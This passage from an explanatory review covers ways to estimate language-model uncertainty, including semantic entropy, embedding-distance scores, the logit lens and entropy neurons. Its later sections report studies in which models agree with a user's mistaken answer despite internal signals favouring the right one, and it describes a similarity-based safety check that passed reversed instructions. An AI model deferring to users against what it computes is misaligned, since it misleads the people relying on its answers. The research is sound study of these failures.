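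The results also depend on who or what grades the answers. Mittal and Mittal report that *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) checked ROUGE, a common grader based on word overlap, against human judgement. It found that ROUGE had very low precision and that, with ROUGE as the grader, answer length could predict errors about as well as some complex methods. In Mittal and Mittal's own test on TruthfulQA, an automatic grader based on word overlap marked about 60% of answers right, which they consider implausibly high for such small models. With that grader, all four scores they tested performed close to chance.

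*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) made a larger and cleaner comparison, using a language model as the grader. When the wrong answers varied between samples, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 across four models and two datasets. The answer's mean log-probability had a lower AUROC in all eight comparisons, ranging from 0.65 to 0.86. Drawing more samples seems to be worth the extra computation for detecting unstable errors.

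### When are two answers the same?

Some of the remaining mistakes come from how the answers are grouped. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The year doesn't entail the date, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) describes this as a general problem with two-way entailment, which separates answers that are compatible but differ in precision, such as "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century".

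Longer answers make this worse, because they contain more details that can differ. In tests of Llama-3.1-8B, *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.83 between average answer length and the number of groups. If ten long answers form ten groups, discrete semantic entropy is 2.30 nats whether they differ in one minor detail or in everything.

Farquhar and colleagues avoided this by splitting long texts into single claims. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. They then computed semantic entropy over those answers and the original claim. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true, but it requires many more model calls, and someone still has to decide what counts as one claim.

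### Errors that repeat

If a model gives the same answer ten times, its semantic entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues excluded consistent errors from their definition of confabulation, and Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024) that the method won't catch them.

These mistakes are common. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) looked at questions on which all of a model's sampled answers had the same meaning, so semantic entropy was zero. Its results imply that Qwen3-8B was wrong on 44% of these questions in a Chinese factual test and 25% in an English trivia test. For Baidu's larger ERNIE model, the shares were 23% and 14%.

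Larger models don't seem to solve the problem. Tan and colleagues counted an error as self-consistent if 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all agreed with the model's main answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as size increased, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If this continues in stronger models, semantic entropy will fail to detect a growing share of their errors.

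On these self-consistent errors, the AUROC of semantic entropy fell to between 0.36 and 0.54. The test's design almost guaranteed this, because it selected wrong answers on which the samples agreed, while the samples disagreed on some of the right answers. The drop in other scores is more informative. Mean log-probability had an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.63 and P(True) had 0.53 to 0.75, so the model's own probabilities were of limited use for detecting these errors.

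Ma, Pan and colleagues tried to use the logits to detect wrong answers. Softmax discards the logits' overall level, which might be higher on familiar material. On questions where all the answers agreed, averaging the logits of the answer tokens gave an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67, which is weak but better than the 0.50 of semantic entropy. The researchers concede that the training loss doesn't fix the size of the logits, so it may not be comparable across questions.

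A second model helps more. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore gave each answer to another model and trained a probe on that model's hidden states. Combining this probe with one on the first model's hidden states raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. Shared errors, such as popular misconceptions, would presumably remain hard to detect.

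A model can repeat an error even when it is able to give the right answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model reliably answered correctly, then added an introduction, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and some answers became wrong. They measured certainty by first-token probability, by the margin and by semantic entropy, and for each measure they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were classed as certain. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, found 9% to 43%.

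In these cases the model's answer is stable when only the random seed changes, but not when the prompt changes. Ordinary semantic entropy is measured by varying only the seed. Sampling answers to several versions of a question would expose some of these errors, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest rephrasing the question as an extension of their method.

### Missing knowledge and questions with many good answers

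High semantic entropy is ambiguous too. A model might name ten different rivers when asked for a river in France, all correct, and guess ten different towns when asked for the birthplace of an obscure painter. If the ten answers are equally likely, semantic entropy is 2.30 nats in both cases, but it signals a likely error only in the second.

Statisticians call uncertainty from missing knowledge *epistemic* and uncertainty that would remain however much one learned *aleatoric*. Farquhar and colleagues don't separate the two, though they say their method detects errors caused by a lack of knowledge. But *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) derives semantic entropy as the aleatoric part of a model's uncertainty. The epistemic part depends on how much the model's predictions differ from those of other models that fit the training data well,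 which is very hard to estimate for large models. If all those models give equal probability to the same ten towns, their predictions don't differ, so the whole 2.30 nats counts as aleatoric. Yet the painter was born in one town, and a document could settle which. The label "aleatoric" here describes randomness in the model's output and doesn't show whether the question has one right answer.

One practical approach is to clarify the question. "Who won the World Cup in 2019?" could refer to women's football, men's rugby or men's cricket, which the United States, South Africa and England won, respectively. If a model gives each answer a third of the time, the semantic entropy is 1.10 nats. If it always gives the same answer once the sport is specified, all of that entropy came from the question's ambiguity. If the answers still vary, the model probably doesn't know. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026)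 notes that such methods need many runs per question, so they are too slow for uses like live medical advice. Clarification also helps less with the French rivers question, which is clear but has many answers. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds that adding a signal of ambiguity makes uncertainty a better predictor of errors, but its trained models need examples that people have labelled as ambiguous or not.

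*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) instead compares a small model with a large one. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one right continuation, while "Vänern is" has many. If the small model's next-token prediction is uncertain and the large model's is confident, the small model's uncertainty probably comes from missing knowledge. If both predictions are uncertain, the text is probably open-ended.

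The researchers took tokens on which LLaMA 7B had an entropy of 2 to 3 bits. They labelled each token by whether a larger LLaMA model's entropy on it was close to zero or also 2 to 3 bits, then trained a linear probe to predict the label from the small model's hidden states alone. The probe had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.94 on new Wikipedia text, compared with 0.54 for the small model's own entropy. The probe was trained only on Wikipedia, but it reached about 0.8 on computer code. So the small model's hidden states contain more information about the type of uncertainty than its entropy does.

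The task was easier than it would be in practice because the researchers had left out tokens on which the large model's entropy was intermediate. With those tokens included, accuracy fell to about 75%. The labels are also imperfect, since a fact that neither model knows counts as open-ended text.

Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs no large model or training. They take one of the small model's likely next tokens, say "Finland", and give the model a prompt made of "Vänern is the largest lake in Finland", a marker for the start of a new document, and "Vänern is the largest lake in". If the model doesn't know the right answer, Sweden, it should tend to copy "Finland", which lowers the entropy of its next-token prediction. After "Vänern is", seeing how one document continues doesn't help much in predicting how another will, so the entropy should fall less. They repeat this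 for several candidate tokens and use the lowest entropy as the score.

On LLaMA models, this method had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the original entropy. Removing the document marker lowered one result from 0.68 to 0.56. On the Pythia models, the method was close to chance. It also operates on single tokens, so different wordings of the same meaning are again a problem.

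## What does the geometry of embeddings show about uncertainty?

Semantic entropy relies on a yes-or-no judgement of whether two answers mean the same thing. Distances between vectors can measure degrees of similarity, and researchers have built several confidence scores from them. These scores can reveal different things depending on which vectors they compare.

An input token embedding is the same wherever the token occurs, so it can't show how sure a model is of a particular answer. The vector for "bank", for example, is identical in a text about rivers and a text about loans. A hidden state also reflects the text before the token. A *sentence embedding* usually comes from a separate encoder, a network trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. It depends only on the words of the answer, so the encoder produces the same vector for "Paris" whether the model was nearly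 certain or made a lucky guess.

### Cosine similarity

The usual measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction is the dot product, the same multiply-and-add operation that produces a logit. The bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

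A high cosine similarity between two hidden states can mean very little, because hidden states tend to point in similar directions. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured this in three early language models. In GPT-2, two randomly chosen words had an average cosine similarity of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. A large component shared by all the vectors is enough to cause this. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0, but adding (10, 10) to both raises it to 0.995. If random pairs average 0.99, a similarity of 0.95 means that two words are unusually different. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average for random pairs, and found that words in the same sentence were then no more alike in GPT-2 than words picked at random.

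Similarity can also depend on arbitrary choices in training. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied simple recommender systems, which predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. If two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), their cosine similarity is 0. Tripling the first number in every item's vector and dividing the first number in every user's vector by three leaves every prediction unchanged, but raises the two items' similarity to 0.8. Only some training objectives fix this scale. Steck and colleagues show that in one extreme case, every item could be similar only to itself.

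Their proof covers linear models, though they expect the same problem in deep networks. Because logits are dot products, multiplying each dimension of the final hidden states by a different factor and dividing the matching dimension of the unembedding matrix by that factor would change the cosine similarities but leave every token probability unchanged. Training an encoder on cosine similarity, as many developers do, largely avoids the problem.

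### Distance from familiar inputs

One way to use hidden states is to ask whether a new input resembles inputs the model handles regularly. The researcher collects hidden states for many familiar inputs and computes their mean $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. The *Mahalanobis distance* of a new hidden state $h$ is

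$$\mathrm{MD}(h) = (h-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)$$

(Many textbooks take the square root, which doesn't change the ranking.) Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the two usually rise and fall together, with a covariance of 0.8. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at the same Euclidean distance from the mean. But the first has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.1 and the second a distance of 10, because familiar inputs rarely have one high number and one low one.

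Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested this on a model that summarises BBC news articles. They averaged the final layer's hidden states over each summary to get an embedding, then compared how well embedding distance and perplexity separated summaries of BBC articles from summaries of other texts. For articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, distance had an AUROC of 0.94 and perplexity had 0.42, worse than chance. The model often summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". For chat dialogues, distance had an AUROC of 0.99 and perplexity had 0.85.

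Distances computed from the articles instead of the summaries were worse at distinguishing CNN and Daily Mail texts from BBC news, with an AUROC of 0.65. Subtracting the distance to a second distribution, fitted to general web text, raised the AUROC to 0.83. The subtraction removes the effect of features that make a text unusual in general, so the result better reflects how the text differs from BBC news.

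But unfamiliar inputs don't always lead to wrong outputs. A model can correctly add two numbers it has never seen together, and it can also be wrong about familiar material, as when it repeats a common myth about the brain. Ren and colleagues asked people to rate the summaries from 1 to 5, then computed the rank correlation between these ratings and each score, with the sign set so that a higher correlation is better.

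| Score | BBC articles only | All texts together |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Relative distance of the summary | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Both distances and perplexity combined | 0.24 | 0.42 |

Distance was nearly useless for telling good summaries of BBC articles from bad ones. It helped on the mixture because the unfamiliar collections had worse summaries on average. Perplexity had the opposite weakness (its correlation with quality fell to 0.07 on one set of dialogues), so the two scores work better together.

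The method is harder to apply to a general chatbot, whose training text is enormous and usually secret. It also uses a single mean and covariance, which describe one cluster of points, but *Rainproof* (2022) shows that the hidden states of text generators form several. If familiar inputs cluster around −5 and +5, their mean is 0, so an input at 0 is rated as familiar as possible even though it resembles none of them.

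In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) found that distances for whole answers were mostly no better than chance on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Measuring each token's distance and then averaging worked much better. They also fitted the mean and covariance only to tokens from good answers, which made a large difference on some datasets, and trained a regression to combine the distances from all the layers. Because these changes require graded answers, the resulting score is closer to a probe for correctness than to a measure of familiarity alone.

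### Scatter among sampled answers

Other methods sample several answers to one question and measure how far apart their vectors lie. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, introduced the best-known one, *EigenScore*. They sample ten answers and take the hidden state at the last token of each from a middle layer. They then build a ten-by-ten matrix that contains the covariance between every two of these vectors, and compute its eigenvalues, which measure how strongly the vectors extend in each of ten perpendicular directions. Ten identical vectors all point the same way, so one eigenvalue is large and the rest are zero. Because zero has no logarithm, the researchers add 0.001 to each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. The score for $K$ answers is the average logarithm:

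$$E = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log \lambda_i$$

Their examples use logarithms to base 10 and treat a score above −1.74 as a likely error. When asked where the body best absorbs iron, LLaMA-7B gave answers that included the liver, the small intestine and fat. Seven eigenvalues were clearly above the minimum, and the score was −1.40, above the threshold. When asked who had won the most Stanley Cups, the model answered "the detroit red wings" every time. One eigenvalue was 5.24, the other nine were 0.001, and the score was −2.63, well below the threshold. The right answer is the Montreal Canadiens, so EigenScore misses repeated errors just as semantic entropy does. Chen and colleagues clipped extreme values in the hidden states during generation to try to make such errors less uniform, but this raised AUROC by at most 1.8 points.

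A *kernel* measure of scatter makes it easier to see what vectors add to counting meanings. A kernel is a function that gives two answers a similarity, here from 0 to 1. The researcher puts all the similarities in a matrix, divides it by the number of answers so that its eigenvalues add up to 1, and computes the entropy of the eigenvalues:

$$H = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

This is the *von Neumann entropy*. If similarity is 1 between answers with the same meaning and 0 between all others, the eigenvalues are the shares of each meaning. The painter's birthplaces, with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, again give 0.90 nats. Partial similarity between answers lowers the entropy. Suppose half the answers about BSkyB's digital launch are "1998" and half are "1 October 1998". Counting them as two meanings gives 0.69 nats. With a similarity of 0.9 between them, the eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05,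 and the entropy is 0.20 nats.

The similarities can come from an entailment model or from an encoder. *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (2026) uses an encoder and a kernel whose value decreases with distance, then turns the similarities into a graph before computing the entropy. Using an encoder saves computation because ten answers require processing only ten texts, while checking every pair for entailment in both directions takes 90 comparisons.

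Partial similarity helps only if nearby answers are compatible. In another example from Chen and colleagues, the question was who said "have you no sense of decency". The samples named Joseph Welch five times, Joseph McCarthy (the man Welch was rebuking) four times and Joe Stalin once. Counted as three meanings, they have an entropy of 0.94 nats. EigenScore was −1.85, on the confident side of the threshold. The test counted this as a success because the model's main answer, Welch, happened to be right, even though the samples split almost evenly between two incompatible answers.

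### Predicting semantic entropy from one hidden state

All these methods need several answers per question. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) sampled several answers only while building the detector. For each training question, they saved a hidden state from one answer, then sampled ten more answers and computed their semantic entropy. They labelled each question as high or low entropy and fitted a logistic regression to predict the label from the hidden state. At test time, this probe needs only one hidden state, and no stage requires knowing the right answers.

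The probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high or low with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. They did almost as well with the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. Some of the highest scores came from a biomedical dataset with many yes-no questions, where a probe could do well just by detecting the type of question.

A better test added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although its training data included no questions with passages. This makes it unlikely that the probe had learned only which topics are hard.

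Kossen and colleagues tested how well the probes predict errors on new datasets by training them on all but one dataset and testing them on the one left out. Their AUROC was on average 2 to 10 points higher than that of probes trained directly on correctness, depending on the model and answer length. On datasets used in training, the two types performed about equally well. The researchers suggest that a model's uncertainty is easier to read from its hidden states than correctness, which depends on facts outside the model. But the probes did worse than sampling ten answers, and like semantic entropy, they presumably miss errors that the model repeats.

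### Comparisons with token confidence

EigenScore's early results looked strong. On questions about a passage, LLaMA-7B's EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.80, against 0.64 for perplexity, though perplexity was slightly ahead on trivia. Chen and colleagues graded answers by word overlap or by the cosine similarity between the answer and the reference. *The Illusion of Progress* repeated the comparison on newer models, grading answers both by word overlap (ROUGE) and with a language model. These are average AUROCs over three datasets.

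| Score | Llama-3.1-8B, ROUGE | Llama-3.1-8B, model grader | Mistral-7B, ROUGE | Mistral-7B, model grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |

EigenScore performs best of the three when answers are graded with ROUGE. With the more reliable model grader, it does worse than semantic entropy on both models and worse than perplexity on Llama. Answer length may explain part of the difference. ROUGE tends to give long answers lower scores, and long answers also tend to vary more, so a measure of scatter like EigenScore can predict ROUGE's grading errors.

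Vazhentsev and colleagues compared more methods on Llama-3.1-8B. They scored each method by its *prediction rejection ratio* (PRR), which measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers rises as researchers discard the most uncertain ones. Discarding answers at random scores 0, and discarding them in the ideal order scores 1.

| Score | Trivia (TriviaQA) | Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Maths (GSM8K) | Exams (MMLU) |
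|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Perplexity | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| EigenScore | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Trained token distances | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Trained token distances and answer probability | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.82 |

The sampling methods used only five answers, which may have hurt their results. The trained distances were far worse than plain probability on trivia but better on maths and exams, and the combination was the best on all four datasets. It also added less than 8% to the running time, while the sampling methods at least quadrupled it. But its advantage partly depended on being trained on questions from the same dataset. Training it on other datasets lowered its PRR on TruthfulQA to 0.12, below that of answer probability alone.

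Wang, Moktar and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Measuring Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in LLMs* that token probabilities work better on familiar questions and distance methods on unfamiliar ones. On their unfamiliar questions, which were about invented entities, Mahalanobis distance had a PRR of 0.41 and the probability of the whole answer had −0.37 when a language model graded the answers. When humans graded them, Mahalanobis distance had 0.33, the probability of the whole answer 0.51 and perplexity 0.66. The human grades therefore contradict the conclusion, at least for this dataset and the one small model they tested.

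Results from 2026 are similarly uneven. *Semantic Density* scores an answer by how close other sampled answers are to it in meaning. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), it had an AUROC of 0.76 for a one-billion-parameter Llama model on one benchmark, well above perplexity's 0.63, but only 0.54 on another. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested 16 scores on questions with different sources of uncertainty. On Llama-3.3-70B, Semantic Density's PRR fell from 0.81 to 0.32 when the researchers added one more source, though 0.32 was still the highest of the 16 scores. No geometric score has consistently beaten token confidence, but combining the two often helps.

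### Nearness and agreement

Two texts can have similar embeddings because they share a topic or most of their words, even if they contradict each other. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence saying that additional funding may be available for a grant programme. Changing "may" to "may very well" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original. Negating one of the sentences gave 0.98, so the contradiction scored higher than the near-paraphrase.

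*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) explains why this happens so often. People usually change only a word or two to reverse an instruction but most of the words to restate it faithfully, so an encoder sensitive to wording will put the reversal closer to the original. Frias audited a safety check meant to flag rewritten instructions whose similarity to the original fell below 0.60. It flagged none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One rewrite that turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" had a similarity of 0.96.

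Some embeddings can distinguish such reversals from paraphrases. Frias also compared reversals with paraphrases that kept equally many of the original words. The two best encoders separated them with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90, while the encoder in the audited system was at chance. The test sets were small, with ten pairs of each kind. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes retraining encoders on synthetic examples of negation and hedging to make them more sensitive to both. But when Frias put one of the two best encoders into the safety check and tested it on naturally written rewrites, it still did no better than chance.

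The same weakness affects scores based on how widely the vectors of sampled answers scatter. If a model says half the time that a drug is safe and half the time that it isn't, the two answers contradict each other but may have nearly identical vectors. The weakness also affects grading. Frias found that a widely available answer grader, which accepts any answer with a similarity of at least 0.8 to the reference, accepted between 43% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the encoder.

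Two vectors can be close together and still encode the difference between a claim and its denial. Suppose each vector has 100 numbers, all equal to 1, except that one number is −1 in the second vector because its sentence contains "not". Their cosine similarity is 0.98, yet a probe that uses only that number would tell them apart every time. Larger differences contribute more to overall distance, and the difference between a claim and its denial may be small. Researchers who look for truth in hidden states therefore search for particular directions instead of comparing overall distances.

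## How does the network set the confidence of its output?

A language model applies its unembedding matrix only after the last layer. In 2020, the blogger nostalgebraist applied it to earlier layers as well, to see which token the model would predict if the computation stopped there. Researchers have since used this method, called the *logit lens*, to watch predictions change from layer to layer. Others have found parts of the last layer that adjust how confident a prediction is while barely affecting which token is most likely.

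### Reading earlier layers

The logit lens is possible because each layer adds an update to the hidden state instead of replacing it. If $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, and $u_{\ell+1}$ to $u_L$ are the updates from the remaining layers, the final logits are

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell + u_{\ell+1} + \dots + u_L)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and Norm rescales the hidden state to a standard size just before the unembedding. The logit lens leaves out the later updates and computes $W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)$.

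Suppose, ignoring the rescaling, that the hidden state after layer 20 gives "Sydney" a logit of 2.0 and "Canberra" 1.0, and that the later layers add 1.5 to "Canberra" and nothing to "Sydney". The lens shows "Sydney" at layer 20, but "Canberra" has the higher logit in the model's output, 2.5 to 2.0.

The method assumes that earlier layers encode predictions in the same format as the last one. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that this assumption often fails. With BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token in more than half the layers was often the model's input token. With GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some tokens. When averaged over many texts, its predictions differed from the model's final predictions by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of a small and a large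 Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits.

This bias is a problem for treating the readings from successive layers as a belief being updated. A rational person's beliefs shouldn't shift in a direction that others can predict. If the lens always gives "the" too little probability at layer 10, someone who knows this could bet on "the" at those odds and make a profit on average.

Belrose and colleagues therefore developed the *tuned lens*, which first learns a correction for each layer:

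$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h + b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ translate the hidden state into the last layer's format. Training adjusts only these two to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's own final prediction. Unlike a probe for truth, the lens is trained without labels for which answers are right. Its predictions had much lower perplexity and much less bias than the logit lens's.

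*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied tuned lenses to four models as they continued Wikipedia articles. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third in the final output. By the last layer, about 80% of those early predictions had changed.

A lens trained to match the final output will fall back on common words whenever the hidden state contains little useful information. Its early predictions therefore show how little the first layers have worked out. The researchers describe these predictions as statistical guesses, but the model itself may not be guessing anything at that point.

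### Does the model use what the lens shows?

A readable prediction at some layer doesn't prove that the rest of the network uses it. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token. A tuned lens could also output an answer before the model has computed it. For example, if an early hidden state encodes only that a text is about Australia's government, the lens may still predict "Canberra" because it learned in training that such texts often continue with that word.

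To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the hidden state and observe the output. Belrose and colleagues found the directions whose removal most changed the tuned lens's prediction, then removed the same directions from the hidden states of the running model. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the directions that mattered more to the lens also mattered more to the model's output (rank correlation 0.89). So the lens and the model rely on similar features overall, though this doesn't show that the model used the lens's top token in any particular case.

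*Activation patching* is a more specific test. Researchers copy internal vectors from one run of the model into another and check how the output changes. Gupta and colleagues' lens suggested that, on exam questions, Pythia-6.9B first moves the option letters to the top of the ranking, then chooses among them in later layers. To test this, they copied a hidden state from a task with the answers "positive" and "negative" into a run on an exam question. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in an early layer, but tended to answer "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a later one. The switch happened at about the same layers as in the lens results.

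### When middle layers favour the right answer

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) report the best-known case of a model's layers giving different answers. They gave models up to 40 examples of a classification task, all with consistently wrong labels, followed by a new item. In one toy task, the examples labelled vegetables such as "beet" as sports. In GPT-J, accuracy measured with the logit lens was about the same with correct and false examples up to layer 13. After that, it kept rising with correct examples but fell with false ones.

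If the later layers cause the errors, switching them off should raise accuracy. The table shows average percentage accuracy over 14 datasets, after correcting for the model's general preference for some labels.

| Model | False examples, full model | False examples, late layers off | Correct examples, full model | Correct examples, late layers off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
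| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

The standard errors are about 1.5 points, so only GPT-J's gain is clear. The researchers traced much of the effect to a few *attention heads*, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier positions. These heads copy the labels of similar earlier examples. Removing five of them closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and false examples and barely reduced accuracy on correct ones. Belrose and colleagues later found the same pattern in BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where the plain logit lens fails.

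Halawi and colleagues conjecture that the model "knows" the right answer and imitates the wrong one. But if every vegetable in a document so far is labelled "sport", the best forecast of the next vegetable's label is also "sport", so the later layers are doing what pretraining rewards. The middle layers' answer may only be what the network would predict without taking the examples' labels into account.

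*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports a sharper reversal in Llama-3.2-1B. All eight examples had the label "cat", and the new item described a dog. The logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" nearly 100% of the time at layers 9 to 11, but 0% by layer 14. With a balanced prompt, in which half the examples had the label "dog", the figure was again nearly 100% in the middle layers, then fell to 49%. Liu concludes that the model computes the right answer and then overrides it. However, the test scored only items about dogs, so a lens that always ranked "dog" above "cat" at those layers would also score 100%. Liu also used activation patching, which doesn't depend on the lens. Copying vectors from the balanced prompt into five layers restored 89% of the lost probability. This confirms that the misleading labels act through those layers, but doesn't establish that the middle layers had identified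 the animal as a dog.

Other follow-ups found no strong early preference for the right answer. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) added a user's mistaken opinion to exam questions, such as "I believe the right answer is B". Seven models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens showed the user's answer pulling ahead around layer 19, but the right answer had no strong lead at any earlier layer. The opinion seems to have stopped a preference for the right answer from forming, rather than overriding one as the paper's title suggests.

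The pattern may also be weaker in larger models. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, took a logit-lens signal for the right answer and compared its peak in the middle layers with its level at the end. The peak was 127% higher in Gemma-2-2B, but no higher in Llama-3.1-70B. The comparison covers only three models, but researchers still can't assume that a model's middle layers are more truthful than its output.

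### Entropy neurons

The layers also determine how far the most likely token is ahead of the others. Each layer contains thousands of *neurons*, small units that each compute one number, the activation. Each neuron multiplies its own fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the hidden state.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studied a group of neurons in the last layer whose weight vectors were unusually long but had almost no direct effect on the logits. Training penalises large weights, so long vectors with no function should have shrunk. Earlier researchers had named them *entropy neurons* because they seemed to affect the entropy of the output, but nobody had explained how.

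GPT-2 Small's hidden states have 768 dimensions, and about a dozen directions in that space have almost no effect on the unembedding matrix's output. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into those directions, which makes the hidden state larger but adds almost nothing to the dot products that produce the logits. The rescaling step then divides the hidden state by this larger size, which shrinks all the logits together.

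Suppose a hidden state has size $r$, none of it in the ignored directions, and an entropy neuron adds a vector of size $n$ in those directions. The two are at right angles, so by Pythagoras's theorem the rescaling multiplies every logit by

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2+n^2}}$$

If $n$ is 1.73 times $r$, this factor is one half, which has the same effect as a temperature of 2. In the earlier example with three directors' names, the probability of "David" falls from 0.66 to 0.50, but the ranking of the names doesn't change.

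But a user normally sets one temperature for the whole text, whereas a neuron's activation depends on the context, so the network can lower its confidence on one token and not on the next. Lower confidence raises the loss a little when the leading token is right and reduces it by more when the model is badly wrong. In the example, halving the logits raises the loss by 0.27 nats if "David" comes next but lowers it by 0.68 nats if "Sofia" does.

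Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism by *ablation*, which here meant fixing a neuron's activation at its average value. They measured how much this changed the loss, first normally and then with the rescaling factor held constant. Holding the factor constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of ablation's effect on the loss, and in some cases nearly all.

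The study found entropy neurons in all seven models it examined: Phi-2, Gemma 2B, LLaMA2 7B, two sizes of GPT-2 and two of Pythia. Rescaling accounted for about 80% of the neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma. In LLaMA2 7B, ablating these neurons changed the entropy of the output but rarely its top token.

One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small lowers the model's confidence that repeated text will continue. Researchers gave the model 100 tokens of ordinary text twice in a row. During the second copy, the model could use the first to predict each token, so the entropy of its output fell. The neuron's activation also changed sharply. When the researchers kept that activation from rising above its first-copy average, the entropy fell by up to a further 70%. Disabling three attention heads that detect repetition returned the activation almost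 to its first-copy level, so the neuron was responding to the repetition.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues disabled the mechanism in another way, by replacing the variable rescaling in GPT-2 models with division by a constant and briefly retraining the models. Ablating the three main entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium then had no effect on the loss, as expected under this explanation. The model also became overconfident, and its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The researchers suspect that other changes contributed to a drop this large.

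Post-training often makes models overconfident, but *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found little sign that it does so by weakening entropy neurons. Base models and their post-trained versions had largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights. The comparison used only the weights, so post-training could still change how strongly the neurons activate.

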